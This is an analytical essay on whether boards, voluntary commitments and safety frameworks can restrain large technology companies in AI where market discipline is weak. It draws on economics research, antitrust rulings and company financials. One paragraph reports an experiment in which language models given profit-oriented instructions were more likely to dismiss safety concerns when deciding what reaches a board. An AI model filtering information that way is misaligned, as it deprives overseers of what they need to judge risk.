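# Corporate governance and safety commitments at large technology companies as a substitute for market discipline

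## What is market discipline, and what would replace it?

Market discipline is the pressure that rivals, customers, investors, lenders and possible acquirers put on a company. Customers and lenders can take their money elsewhere, and shareholders or an acquirer can replace the managers. Where that pressure is weak, something else has to restrain the people in charge, and the usual candidates are the company's own board of directors, internal review committees and public promises. These are part of corporate governance, which economists tend to define narrowly. Tirole (2005), in *The Theory of Corporate Finance*, defines it as the ways a company's financiers make sure they get a return on their money. That definition leaves out people who have no money in the company but may suffer from what it does, and advanced AI could affect a great many of them.

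The companies at issue are Google (a subsidiary of Alphabet), Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, and most of them take part in AI in several ways. Google develops the Gemini models and Amazon the Nova models. Both also rent computing power to other developers through their cloud businesses, and both own large stakes in a competitor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much computing it uses. Microsoft also develops models, sells Claude through its cloud, owns Anthropic shares and has long been a major investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Apple mainly makes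 devices, and it decides which AI features, its own or other developers', reach users of its phones and computers.

The decision that matters for safety may be a cloud contract, an investment, or the choice of what to install on a billion phones, rather than the release of a model. The overlap also makes it harder to say which companies are rivals. Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and competition does not affect a company in quite the textbook way when it profits from its competitor's success.

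### Jensen's four control forces

In *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, his much-cited presidential address to the American Finance Association, the financial economist Michael Jensen (1993) counted only four forces that can correct managers whose decisions depart from what is best for society. They are the capital markets, the legal and regulatory system, the markets in which a company sells its products and buys its inputs, and the internal control system headed by the board.

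In product markets, a company that does not offer what customers want at a competitive price will eventually fail, but by then there may be little left to save. Capital markets can force change earlier, mainly through takeovers, in which an outsider buys enough shares to install new managers. Jensen's example was the tyre industry. Radial tyres last three to five times as long as the older kind, so the world needed only about a third of its tyre-making capacity, yet managers kept investing in the hope that somebody else would close first. Every major American tyre company went through a takeover or a restructuring in the 1980s, and the industry shut 37 plants between 1977 and 1987. Jensen estimated that changes forced by capital markets usually take one and a half to three years. He thought law and regulation were far too blunt for dealing with wasteful management, although he admired the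 court-ordered breakup of the telephone company AT&T.

That leaves the board of directors, which shareholders elect to oversee the managers. Jensen described its job as hiring, firing and paying the chief executive and giving high-level advice. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. How far this duty extends to AI risk depends on the case law.

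Jensen thought that most boards did their job badly unless a crisis forced them to act. General Motors removed its chief executive in 1992, after losing $6.5 billion in the previous two years and avoiding major changes in strategy for a decade. General Mills changed course without a crisis, but took more than ten years to do it. He allowed some exceptions, such as General Electric, but credited that one more to the persuasiveness of its chief executive, Jack Welch, than to its governance. He attributed boards' poor performance to ordinary features of how they work. The chief executive almost always sets the board's agenda and decides what information it sees. Directors prize courtesy over frankness and own little of the company's stock. The chief executive often also chairs the board, and so presides over his or her own evaluation.

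Jensen faced a similar question after court decisions, state laws and limits on financing had largely ended the takeover wave by 1990. The yearly value of corporate deals fell from $340 billion in 1988 to $96 billion in 1991. Internal control would have to do what takeovers had done, and Jensen doubted that it could without reform. But he wanted boards to stop managers from wasting shareholders' money, which shareholders support. They generally don't support a board that holds back a profitable AI product for the sake of strangers, so that board has a harder job than the one boards were already failing at in Jensen's time.

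A company's share structure can also make takeovers impossible. Under a dual-class structure, one class of shares carries more votes than another, so founders can control a company while owning a minority of it. In *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Ma and Shleifer (2025) recount Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's classic 1988 argument against this. A single vote is worth almost nothing to a small shareholder, so if votes trade separately from the right to profits, a bidder can buy control cheaply without paying for the profits. With one vote per share, the bidder has to pay for both. A founder who already holds most of the votes need not worry about bidders. Anthropic has gone further than most companies. The stock that Amazon and Google own in it carries no vote, and Lichtenberg reports that its seven co-founders keep control through a single special share.

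### Failing shareholders and harming outsiders

People often confuse two complaints about companies. One is that managers serve themselves at the expense of shareholders, which economists call the agency problem. Ma and Shleifer divide it into low effort, perks, excessive growth and self-dealing. For example, a chief executive might spend tens of billions training an AI model for the prestige of leading the field, when licensing another company's model would earn shareholders more.

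The other complaint is about externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction and are therefore missing from its price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an AI system that lets users create sexual images of people without their consent. The victims are neither customers nor shareholders, so the product's price does not reflect the harm to them, and the managers who sell it may still be serving their shareholders well.

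DuPont, the American chemical company, shows that a company can serve its shareholders and still harm the public. For six decades it emitted PFOA, a toxic chemical that did irreparable damage to health and the environment. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) ask why litigation, regulation and reputation all failed to deter it for so long. Using internal documents that came out at trial, they ruled out ignorance, bad luck and bad governance. The pollution eventually cost DuPont around a billion dollars. But given the chances of getting caught, it had been the profitable choice at the time, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. Managers who served shareholders better would have made the same choice.

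A small model makes the conflict exact. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, imagine a company that must choose between a clean action and a dirty one. The clean action earns a profit of π_clean and harms nobody. The dirty one earns π_dirty and does damage d to outsiders. The interesting case is

π_dirty > π_clean > π_dirty − d,

where the dirty action makes more money but leaves society as a whole worse off. Suppose that dirty earns 100 and does damage of 50, while clean earns 80. Society gains 80 from clean and only 50 from dirty. Let λ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a decision-maker puts on harm to others. That person chooses clean only if

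λ > (π_dirty − π_clean) / d,

which with these numbers means a λ above 20/50, or 0.4. Somebody who cares about outsiders a little, but less than that, picks dirty. Now add a takeover. A company committed to the clean action is worth 80 to its shareholders, and a bidder who cares only about money can offer up to 100 for it and switch. Hart and Zingales accordingly see takeovers as pushing companies towards profit even where many shareholders have a conscience, part of a tendency that they call amoral drift.

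The traditional reply, which Hart and Zingales trace to Milton Friedman, is that companies should make money and leave good works to their owners, who can spend the dividends as they like. This works when the owners can undo the harm at reasonable cost. But Hart and Zingales argue that a Walmart shareholder who worries about mass shootings would do better to stop the company from selling high-capacity gun magazines than to donate the profit to gun control. Much AI harm looks similarly hard to reverse, since shareholders can't use their dividends to retract an intimate image once it has spread.

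Market discipline reduces the agency problem but can make externalities worse, because it limits managerial slack, the room managers have to depart from maximum profit without losing their jobs or the company. Managers can use slack to fund vanity projects, but also to fund three more months of safety testing that no customer asked for. These uses are hard to distinguish within agency theory. Jensen and William Meckling's founding 1976 paper listed charitable contributions among managers' perquisites, alongside pleasant offices and an unnecessarily large computer. Competition reduces slack for all of these uses, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious one.

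Market pressure does favor safety when the victims are the customers themselves, as when a cloud service leaks its clients' data. Markets are also good at singling out an unusually reckless company. The Bank for International Settlements (2003), which serves central banks, observed that financial markets are much better at this than at closing the gap between what is rational for each institution and what is desirable for all of them. If every AI developer trims its testing by the same amount, no company stands out for the market to punish.

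Managers who face less market pressure will not necessarily use that freedom well. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), Jensen argued that a company needs a single goal because nobody can maximise two things at once, and that market value is the right goal for society "in the absence of externalities and monopoly". Both conditions are in doubt for giant AI companies. But his concern about accountability still applies, because a manager who answers to several goals can excuse failure at any of them by pointing to another. Hart and Zingales also concede that giving managers ethical latitude may let them disguise self-interest. Weakening market discipline makes restraint possible, but whether anyone exercises it depends on what replaces that discipline.

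### Four tests for a substitute

Besides boards and review committees, two kinds of promise might replace market discipline. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required when the company made it. The best-known are the eight that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against them. A frontier safety framework is a more specific promise, in which a company publishes rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and says what must follow if a test is positive. The level of dangerous ability that triggers added safeguards is called a capability threshold. At least 12 companies had such frameworks by late 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), though the frameworks differ in the risks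 they cover, where they set thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

Andrew Crockett, then head of the Bank for International Settlements, wrote in *Market discipline and financial stability* (2001) that market discipline requires market participants to have enough information, the ability to process it, the right incentives and the mechanisms to act. He was speaking of banks, but the conditions apply with little change to substitutes for market discipline. Three tests of a substitute are whether it has information, authority and incentive, and promises must also be durable.

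Jensen complained that chief executives control what boards see. The problem is worse with AI, because few directors could interpret a raw test result even if they saw one. Software may now also filter what reaches the board. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models judged whether a document raised a matter for the board. Models given a profit-oriented instruction were more inclined to dismiss safety concerns. The scenario was simple, with one document per trial, and the effect appeared only in borderline cases, but those are the cases where a board most depends on somebody's judgement about what to pass on.

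One test of a substitute for market discipline is whether it has the authority to stop a release or a contract. *Market Discipline in the Governance of U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (2000) separates monitoring, in which investors assess a bank's condition correctly, from influence, in which managers change course as a result. It found substantial evidence of monitoring but no strong evidence that stock or bond investors regularly influenced what managers did next. The same gap exists inside an AI company when a review committee can write a critical memo but the head of product decides whether to launch. Amazon and Google fail the authority test as shareholders in Anthropic because they have no votes, though they may have more leverage as suppliers of its computing.

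*Incentive to comply.* In Jensen's account, directors respond to bad publicity and to lawsuits, which often follow a sudden fall in the share price. He wanted new directors to invest at least $100,000 of their own money in the company's stock, so that they would feel the consequences of their decisions. That is sensible for an agency problem, but it creates the wrong incentive for an externality, because each director then gains personally when the company profits by harming outsiders. The penalty for ignoring a safety rule therefore has to be something other than a lower share price, such as a lost job, a withheld bonus, a fine or court action.

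A substitute for market discipline should be durable, meaning that it still constrains a company when that hurts the company's interests. Competition continues even when a company finds it inconvenient, but a company can usually withdraw its own promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several forms of AI governance, points out that AI developers revise their commitments unilaterally, and that when one developer weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. A promise is therefore weak evidence of restraint if the company has never had to give anything up to keep it. Cases where keeping it meant turning down a large contract or letting a rival release first are stronger evidence.

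## How much market discipline do the largest technology companies face?

Google's search engine is the best-documented case of a giant technology product that faces little pressure from customers or rivals. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google handled almost 90% of American searches, and about 95% of those on phones. In 2021 it paid Apple, other phone makers and browser developers $26.3 billion to make Google the default search engine.

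Mehta found that in 2020 Google studied what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. He treated this as evidence of monopoly power, since a company with serious rivals would have expected its users to leave. The finding is also a clear example of managerial slack, which managers could use to make a product safer as easily as to make it worse.

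The remedies Mehta ordered in September 2025 were milder than the government wanted. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts, including contracts for its Gemini AI products, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He attributed his restraint partly to generative AI. In his view, AI companies had more money and better technology for challenging Google than almost any search company in decades.

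Both Google and the antitrust enforcers appealed in the search monopoly case. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict thrown out, arguing that it won by competing on the merits, which is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google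 Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

A second case, over the software that places advertisements on websites, ended similarly. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had broken the law, but in September 2026 she declined to break up the business and instead imposed rules of conduct that limit Google's ability to favour itself over rival advertising firms (Law360, *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges have now found Google guilty and left it with its competitive weapons. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side, but the wider record supports his point that courts rarely order breakups. US agencies have tried to break up large technology companies three times and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad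 Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Amazon and Apple still face monopolisation trials.

### Rivalry in frontier AI

The same companies face much stronger competition in AI. Businesses can rent AI models through Amazon's Bedrock service. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) listed new models on Bedrock from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A business that distrusts one of these models can easily switch to another without leaving Amazon's cloud. This puts pressure on the developers, but much less on Amazon, which collects a fee either way.

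Amazon has faced competitive pressure as an AI developer, though. In July 2026 it announced that it was winding down most of its own AI models to focus on frontier models, where competitors had a large head start. This account comes from a shareholder proposal by SOC Investment Group, a persistent critic of AI spending.

AI may also be weakening Google's hold on search, as Mehta expected. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected. A fund manager quoted in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes a fear that AI is "cannibalizing the franchise". Search revenue is still growing, however, and reached $63.4 billion in the third quarter.

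Dominance in one market can also protect a company from competition in another. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, from its online store. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, explains that Amazon did this because a shopper who sends an assistant never sees the advertisements that bring in much of Amazon's profit. Competition from Muse might have forced Amazon to improve its store for shoppers, but Amazon controls the store and could shut the assistant out.

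Some of the biggest AI customers can do little to discipline their suppliers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, Herrera reports. Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to computing suppliers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. A large customer can usually threaten to leave, but Anthropic's fixed commitments remove most of that threat.

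### Takeovers and retained profits

Takeovers provided much of the market discipline in the 1980s, but the largest technology companies are now too big to be taken over. At the end of October 2026, Amazon was worth about $2.7 trillion and Alphabet about $3.5 trillion. The largest equity offering in history was Alphabet's sale of new stock in June, which had a target of about $85 billion, according to *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (Dina, 2026). A cash buyer would need to raise roughly thirty times as much for Amazon and forty times as much for Alphabet. Another very large company could in theory pay with its own shares, but competition authorities would almost certainly object, and Alphabet's founders hold enough votes to block a sale.

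Investors can discipline a company that needs new money by declining to provide it, but for most of the past two decades the largest technology companies did not need any. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), Jensen described how managers whose business produces more cash than it can profitably reinvest can spend the surplus without having to convince anyone outside the company. He wanted them to pay it out to shareholders, or to take on debt so that lenders had a claim on it.

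Accountants define "free cash flow" a little differently, as the cash a business generates minus what it spends on property and equipment. By this measure Amazon had a surplus of $38.2 billion in 2024, but it has since gone. Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). In February 2026 the company planned to spend about $200 billion that year, according to its fourth-quarter release (2026), and in July it raised the figure to $220 billion.

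The table shows Amazon's cash over successive twelve-month periods, in billions of dollars. The figures come from the third-quarter release and Amazon's first-quarter and second-quarter releases (both 2026). The spending column is the difference between the other two.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
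| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Amazon's cash from operations grew by $37.6 billion over the year to September, and its operating margin reached a record 13.9% in the third quarter of 2026. But spending on property and equipment grew by $94.8 billion, mostly for AI, which turned a cash surplus of $14.8 billion into a shortfall of $42.4 billion. Amazon has to cover the shortfall from savings or outside money.

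Alphabet has gone further and sold shares. On June 1 it announced $80 billion of offerings to pay for AI computing, including a $10 billion sale to Berkshire Hathaway (Alphabet, 2026). Strong demand let it enlarge the part that banks sold to investors from $30 billion to about $35 billion, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). Its free cash flow was -$5.9 billion in the second quarter and -$9.1 billion in the third. Gerut reports that Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027.

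The change is uneven. Microsoft's spending on AI infrastructure is also rising sharply, and Herrera puts the expected total for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion in 2026. Apple has mostly stayed out of this spending. In its 2025 fiscal year it spent about $13 billion on capital equipment and about $90 billion on buying back its own shares, so it had no need to raise money from investors.

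Lenders could become more important as the spending grows. SOC Investment Group counts $267 billion of commitments that do not yet appear on Amazon's balance sheet. But lenders receive fixed interest, so they care mainly about whether the borrower can pay. A company with $168 billion a year in cash from operations could pay for a very serious AI accident and still service its debts. Its lenders therefore have little reason to ask about model testing unless they think an accident could threaten the whole company.

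### What do investors punish?

Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on October 29, 2026, the day after it published its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, links the loss to concern about AI spending. Amazon reported its results that evening. Its shares initially fell 5%, according to Herrera, and were down 7% in after-hours trading, according to D'Innocenzio's later report.

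It is unclear how much of these falls was punishment for overspending, because other bad news came out at the same time. Amazon missed analysts' forecasts for revenue and profit, its advertising business grew more slowly than they expected, and it gave a weak profit outlook for the holiday quarter. SOC Investment Group blames the 7% fall on capital spending alone, which was nearly $19 billion above estimates, but it was arguing against that spending. MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) emphasized the slowdown in Alphabet's search business. Alphabet also had an $8.7 billion paper loss on its investments.

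Microsoft had also just reported soaring infrastructure costs, yet its shares slipped only 0.16% on October 29, according to the prices shown with StockStory's *Amazon (NASDAQ:AMZN) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026). Investors seem to tolerate enormous spending when they believe it will pay off and punish it when it comes with signs of weakness elsewhere, though two or three companies on one day are too few to be sure.

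Economists use event studies to separate news about a company from movements in the market as a whole. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using perhaps a year of earlier trading. They then calculate the abnormal return on the day of the event:

AR = R − (α + βR_m),

where R is the share's return that day, R_m is the market's return, and α and β come from the earlier data. For a rough illustration, take the average of Microsoft, Apple and Amazon on October 29 as the expected return. Microsoft lost 0.16%, Apple gained 1.48% and Amazon lost 4.25% before publishing its results, which averages to a loss of about 1%. Alphabet's abnormal return was then about −11.7%. Even this simple calculation has a flaw, because Alphabet's bad news may have caused some of Amazon's fall. And no version of the method can divide one day's return between two pieces of news that arrived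 together.

A product error can sharply lower a company's share price when it suggests that the company is falling behind its competitors. On February 8, 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, nearly 8%, after its new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in an advertisement. The mistake hurt nobody, but Microsoft had presented a search engine with a built-in chatbot the day before, and investors seem to have feared that Google had fallen behind. In February 2024, Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% in a day after Google had to stop Gemini from generating pictures of people because it had produced historically absurd ones. This was closer to a failure of testing, but it too mainly damaged Google's reputation for competence.

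Comparable evidence for safety failures is much harder to get, partly because the companies are so large. Suppose Alphabet's shares move by about 1.5% on an ordinary day for reasons unrelated to the overall market. By the usual statistical standard, an abnormal return must be at least about twice that size for a researcher to distinguish it from noise. For a company worth $3.5 trillion, this means a loss of around $100 billion. The bill DuPont eventually paid for its pollution would be 0.03% of Alphabet's value. Researchers can reduce the noise by averaging over many incidents, but even with a hundred, the average loss would have to be about $10 billion per incident for them to detect it. An event study that finds no reaction to an AI accident at one of these companies is therefore very weak evidence that investors didn't care.

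Researchers have had more success measuring how share prices respond to data breaches, which hurt a company's own customers. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost 2.1% of their market value on average within two days of announcing a breach. But a share price can only reflect the costs that investors expect the company to pay. If a company's AI system does $10 billion of damage to third parties, and investors see a one in ten chance that the company will have to pay for it, its market value should fall by about $1 billion. The rest is an externality, which investors are right to leave out of the share price.

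Investors' explicit demands are also mostly about returns. In November 2026 SOC Investment Group filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the software company Oracle, asking each to report what it earns on its AI investments. In its overview *Artificial Intelligence*, the group acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society. It also points out that none of these companies discloses how much revenue its AI products generate. Without that figure, investors can hardly judge the companies' AI spending, let alone the quality of their safety tests.

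Share prices have so far had little visible influence on the spending. A lower price makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares. After a fall of 12.64%, Alphabet would have to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. But it confirmed its 2026 spending forecast in the same results that set off the fall, and Amazon repeated its own. If investors eventually force a change, the companies could most obviously satisfy them by building fewer data centres, which might slow AI development, or by earning more from existing ones, which gives managers a reason to release products sooner.

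### Insurers and business customers

An insurer has a direct financial interest in preventing accidents. It can charge careless companies more, insist on inspections, or refuse to cover a risk. Some insurers have already moved toward refusing AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, a company that drafts standard insurance contracts, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers worry more about a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once than about one large loss at one client, which they can handle.

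Some firms are trying to price the risk instead of excluding it. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover for losses from faulty AI systems through the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, so a business has to pass tests before it gets cover. Safety advocates hope for this sort of discipline, but it reaches the largest technology companies only indirectly, because they are rich enough to pay most claims themselves. An exclusion matters more to a hospital or bank that uses one of their models and is no longer insured against the model's mistakes.

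Such a customer may then push the risk back to the supplier, as happened with copyright. Businesses worried that authors and artists would sue them over what AI models produced. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend its commercial customers and pay any damages, provided they had used the safety filters built into the product. Google made a similar promise the following month. The threat of lawsuits had turned a harm to outsiders into a problem for paying customers, and the companies responded within months.

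Amazon also sells control over AI systems as a product feature. In its third-quarter release, it promotes Strands Box, which lets developers set rules for what an AI agent may do and which systems it may reach. Amazon presumably expects businesses to want this, since an agent that deletes files or leaks data hurts the business that runs it, but the release is marketing and doesn't show that customers have demanded it. Businesses have much less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger plan a biological attack, because they are unlikely to be sued over it.

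## Does competition make companies more careful or less?

The largest technology companies have few serious rivals in some of their markets and many in AI, so it matters which situation makes a company more careful. Some economists worry that managers without rivals become lazy, and hope that good governance can keep them alert instead. Others worry that competition pushes decent companies into conduct they would rather avoid. Lazy managers mostly cost shareholders money, but misconduct under competitive pressure may hurt anybody.

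### Governance where rivals are missing

The best-known evidence that governance can substitute for competition comes from *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010). The study examines 30 laws that American states passed between 1985 and 1991 to make hostile takeovers harder. The laws typically barred a shareholder who had bought a large stake from merging with the company or selling its assets for three to five years. Corporate raiders needed those assets to repay the debt they took on to buy the company, so the laws made many takeovers impossible. If governance can substitute for competition, losing the threat of a takeover should harm companies with few rivals more than those with many.

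Giroud and Mueller followed almost 11,000 companies from 1976 to 1995. They measured performance by return on assets, which is operating income before depreciation divided by total assets, and competition by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of an industry's companies. An industry of ten equal-sized companies has an index of 0.1, and a monopoly has an index of 1. American internet search would score about 0.8 because Google dominates it.

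They compared each company's return before and after its state passed a law, and subtracted the change over the same period at companies that no such law covered. They then checked whether the remaining difference grew with concentration. In their equation the effect of a law is

effect = β₁ + β₃ × H,

where H is the Herfindahl index, β₁ is the effect in an industry with countless small competitors, and β₃ measures how the effect changes as the industry becomes more concentrated. The laws applied to companies by their state of incorporation, which is often just a legal address. Only 38% of the companies had their headquarters in the state where they were incorporated. Giroud and Mueller could therefore compare companies in the same place and industry that were subject to different laws, which helps to rule out a local recession as the explanation.

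Return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points on average after a law gave managers more freedom. The fall was only 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth of industries, but 1.5 points in the least competitive fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose, but only in the less competitive industries. Capital spending stayed the same, so managers did not use their freedom to expand their companies. Giroud and Mueller think managers preferred a "quiet life" to haggling with suppliers, unions and their own departments. In *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, they also found that weakly governed companies had lower share returns and market values, again only where competition was weak.

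This suggests that governance matters a good deal at a company like Google, whose search business has few rivals. But the form of governance in the main study is the threat of a takeover, which is itself a kind of market discipline. Evidence that this threat can substitute for competition is only indirect evidence that a board or a review committee could.

The average fall in profits may also have had other causes. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argue that studies of these laws ignored the legal setting. They point out that 38 states had earlier and very strong anti-takeover laws until the Supreme Court struck one down in 1982, so many companies that look unprotected in the early data were well protected. In their own test, return on assets fell by 1.7 points. Once they accounted for other takeover laws and court rulings, the fall shrank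 to 0.8 points and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, goes further and finds little reliable evidence that the laws changed what companies did at all. A board can usually adopt a "poison pill" within a day. It gives every shareholder except the bidder rights to new shares, which makes a takeover ruinously expensive. Baker argues that state laws added little once courts had approved poison pills. Both critiques concentrate on the average effect, but the contrast between industries is the more important result here. Still, if the laws barely changed the risk of a takeover, that contrast needs another explanation.

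Even taken at face value, the study shows only that governance can replace competition in serving shareholders. Giroud and Mueller measured profits, costs, wages and share prices, none of which measure harm to outsiders. If a company with $100 billion of assets started spending $1.5 billion a year on safety tests no customer had asked for, its return on assets would fall by 1.5 points, the same drop as in the least competitive industries, and the safety team would look like wasteful overhead in the data. DuPont's pollution would have counted as good performance as long as it was profitable.

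### When rivals cut costs by behaving badly

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. He assumes that a company's owner values ethical behavior but is less willing to give up money for it when poorer. If a competitor starts hiring children because they are cheaper than adults, it can charge less, which lowers the market price and the income of the owner who hires only adults. That owner may then start hiring children too, without having become greedier, and will have to do so or close if competition is strong enough.

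Shleifer's other examples are corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. Corruption best shows that the argument depends on whether a practice gives a company an advantage over its competitors. An importer who bribes a customs officer to overlook a tariff saves money and can undercut honest importers, so competition spreads the practice. A bribe for a permit the company was entitled to only raises its costs, so its competitors have no reason to copy it. In the case of manipulated earnings, companies compete for capital instead of customers. During the technology bubble around 2000, companies that exaggerated their profits could sell shares at higher prices, which pressured others to do the same. This is a reason for some caution about Alphabet's return to selling shares.

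The argument implies that public pressure works best on companies with profits to spare. Shleifer thinks protesters could persuade Nike not to use child labor because its famous name lets it charge more than its costs. "The richer the competitor, the more it will pay for being ethical", he writes. A small shoe factory without that advantage might not survive doing the same. This argument from slack suggests that pressure would work better on large, profitable technology companies than on start-ups struggling to survive.

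Shleifer doubts that markets will correct the problem by themselves, because most shoppers want cheap shoes and do not ask who made them. But he thinks competition may improve behavior in the long run because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement. Their ideas of what is ethical may improve too. This seems plausible for child labor, which rich countries have largely banned. It is less reassuring for a technology that might do serious and irreversible damage before the extra wealth changes anyone's behavior. Shleifer's paper is short and illustrates its argument with examples rather than testing it.

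### "If I don't, someone else will"

Companies that sell something harmful often argue that if they didn't, a competitor would. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, call this the "replacement logic". It assumes that sellers have a conscience but would lose customers by following it, that they care about outcomes rather than their own part in them, and that buyers like the bad conduct. For example, a patient who wants a false sick note will look for another doctor if the first one refuses. Dewatripont and Tirole accept that sellers have a conscience and care about outcomes, and they allow for such buyers, but they find that, under certain conditions, stronger competition does not make sellers behave any worse.

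In the model, each seller chooses a price p and a level of care a. Care costs the seller c(a) per unit. It may also put customers off, and φ(a) is the price cut that would make up for this. Customers therefore respond to p + φ(a), the price adjusted for their dislike of care. Each unit sold affects society by W(a), which improves with care, and the seller weights this effect by α relative to profit.

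Now let a seller take slightly more care and cut the price just enough to keep its customers. Its sales do not change, so no competitor steps in to replace it. On each unit the seller loses the extra cost of care, c′(a), and the price cut, φ′(a), but values the benefit to society at αW′(a). The seller should go on adding care until

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

Neither the number of units sold nor the number of competitors appears in this equation. Suppose extra care costs $2 a unit, requires a $3 price cut and prevents $20 of harm. The seller will take that care if α is above 5/20, or 0.25, whether it has one competitor or fifty.

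A careful company loses more customers when competition is strong, but it also earns less from each one, so the total profit it gives up can stay the same. For example, a company that earns $10 a sale and would lose five sales by being careful gives up $50. With tougher competition, it might lose 50 sales but would have earned only $1 on each, which also comes to $50.

Hart and Zingales describe a similar effect. Suppose a dirty technology costs $6 a unit and a clean one $8. At a market price of $10, choosing the clean technology means giving up $2 a unit in profit. If competition lowers the price to $7, the clean technology loses money, so the clean choice is to close down, which gives up only the $1 a unit that the dirty technology would earn. Competition therefore lowers the cost of acting on conscience, although few managers would want to do so by closing down.

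Dewatripont and Tirole's result depends on sellers being able to change their prices, on the cost of care rising in proportion to sales, and on sellers caring about harm in proportion to what they sell. The first two conditions often don't hold for AI companies. They give away many consumer products, so they can't win customers for those products by cutting prices. When prices are fixed, Dewatripont and Tirole find that stronger competition does reduce care if customers dislike it, because being less careful is the only way left to attract them. If customers value care, competition increases it.

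Safety testing also costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. Suppose a test costs $100 million and prevents $2 of harm per user. A company with 200 million users pays 50 cents per user, so it will run the test if it values preventing a dollar of harm to others at more than 25 cents of its own money. If four companies split the same market equally, each pays $2 per user and will run the test only if it values preventing that dollar of harm at more than a dollar of its own. The dominant company therefore has a stronger reason to test, even if its managers are no more ethical. This would change if competitors shared the cost of testing.

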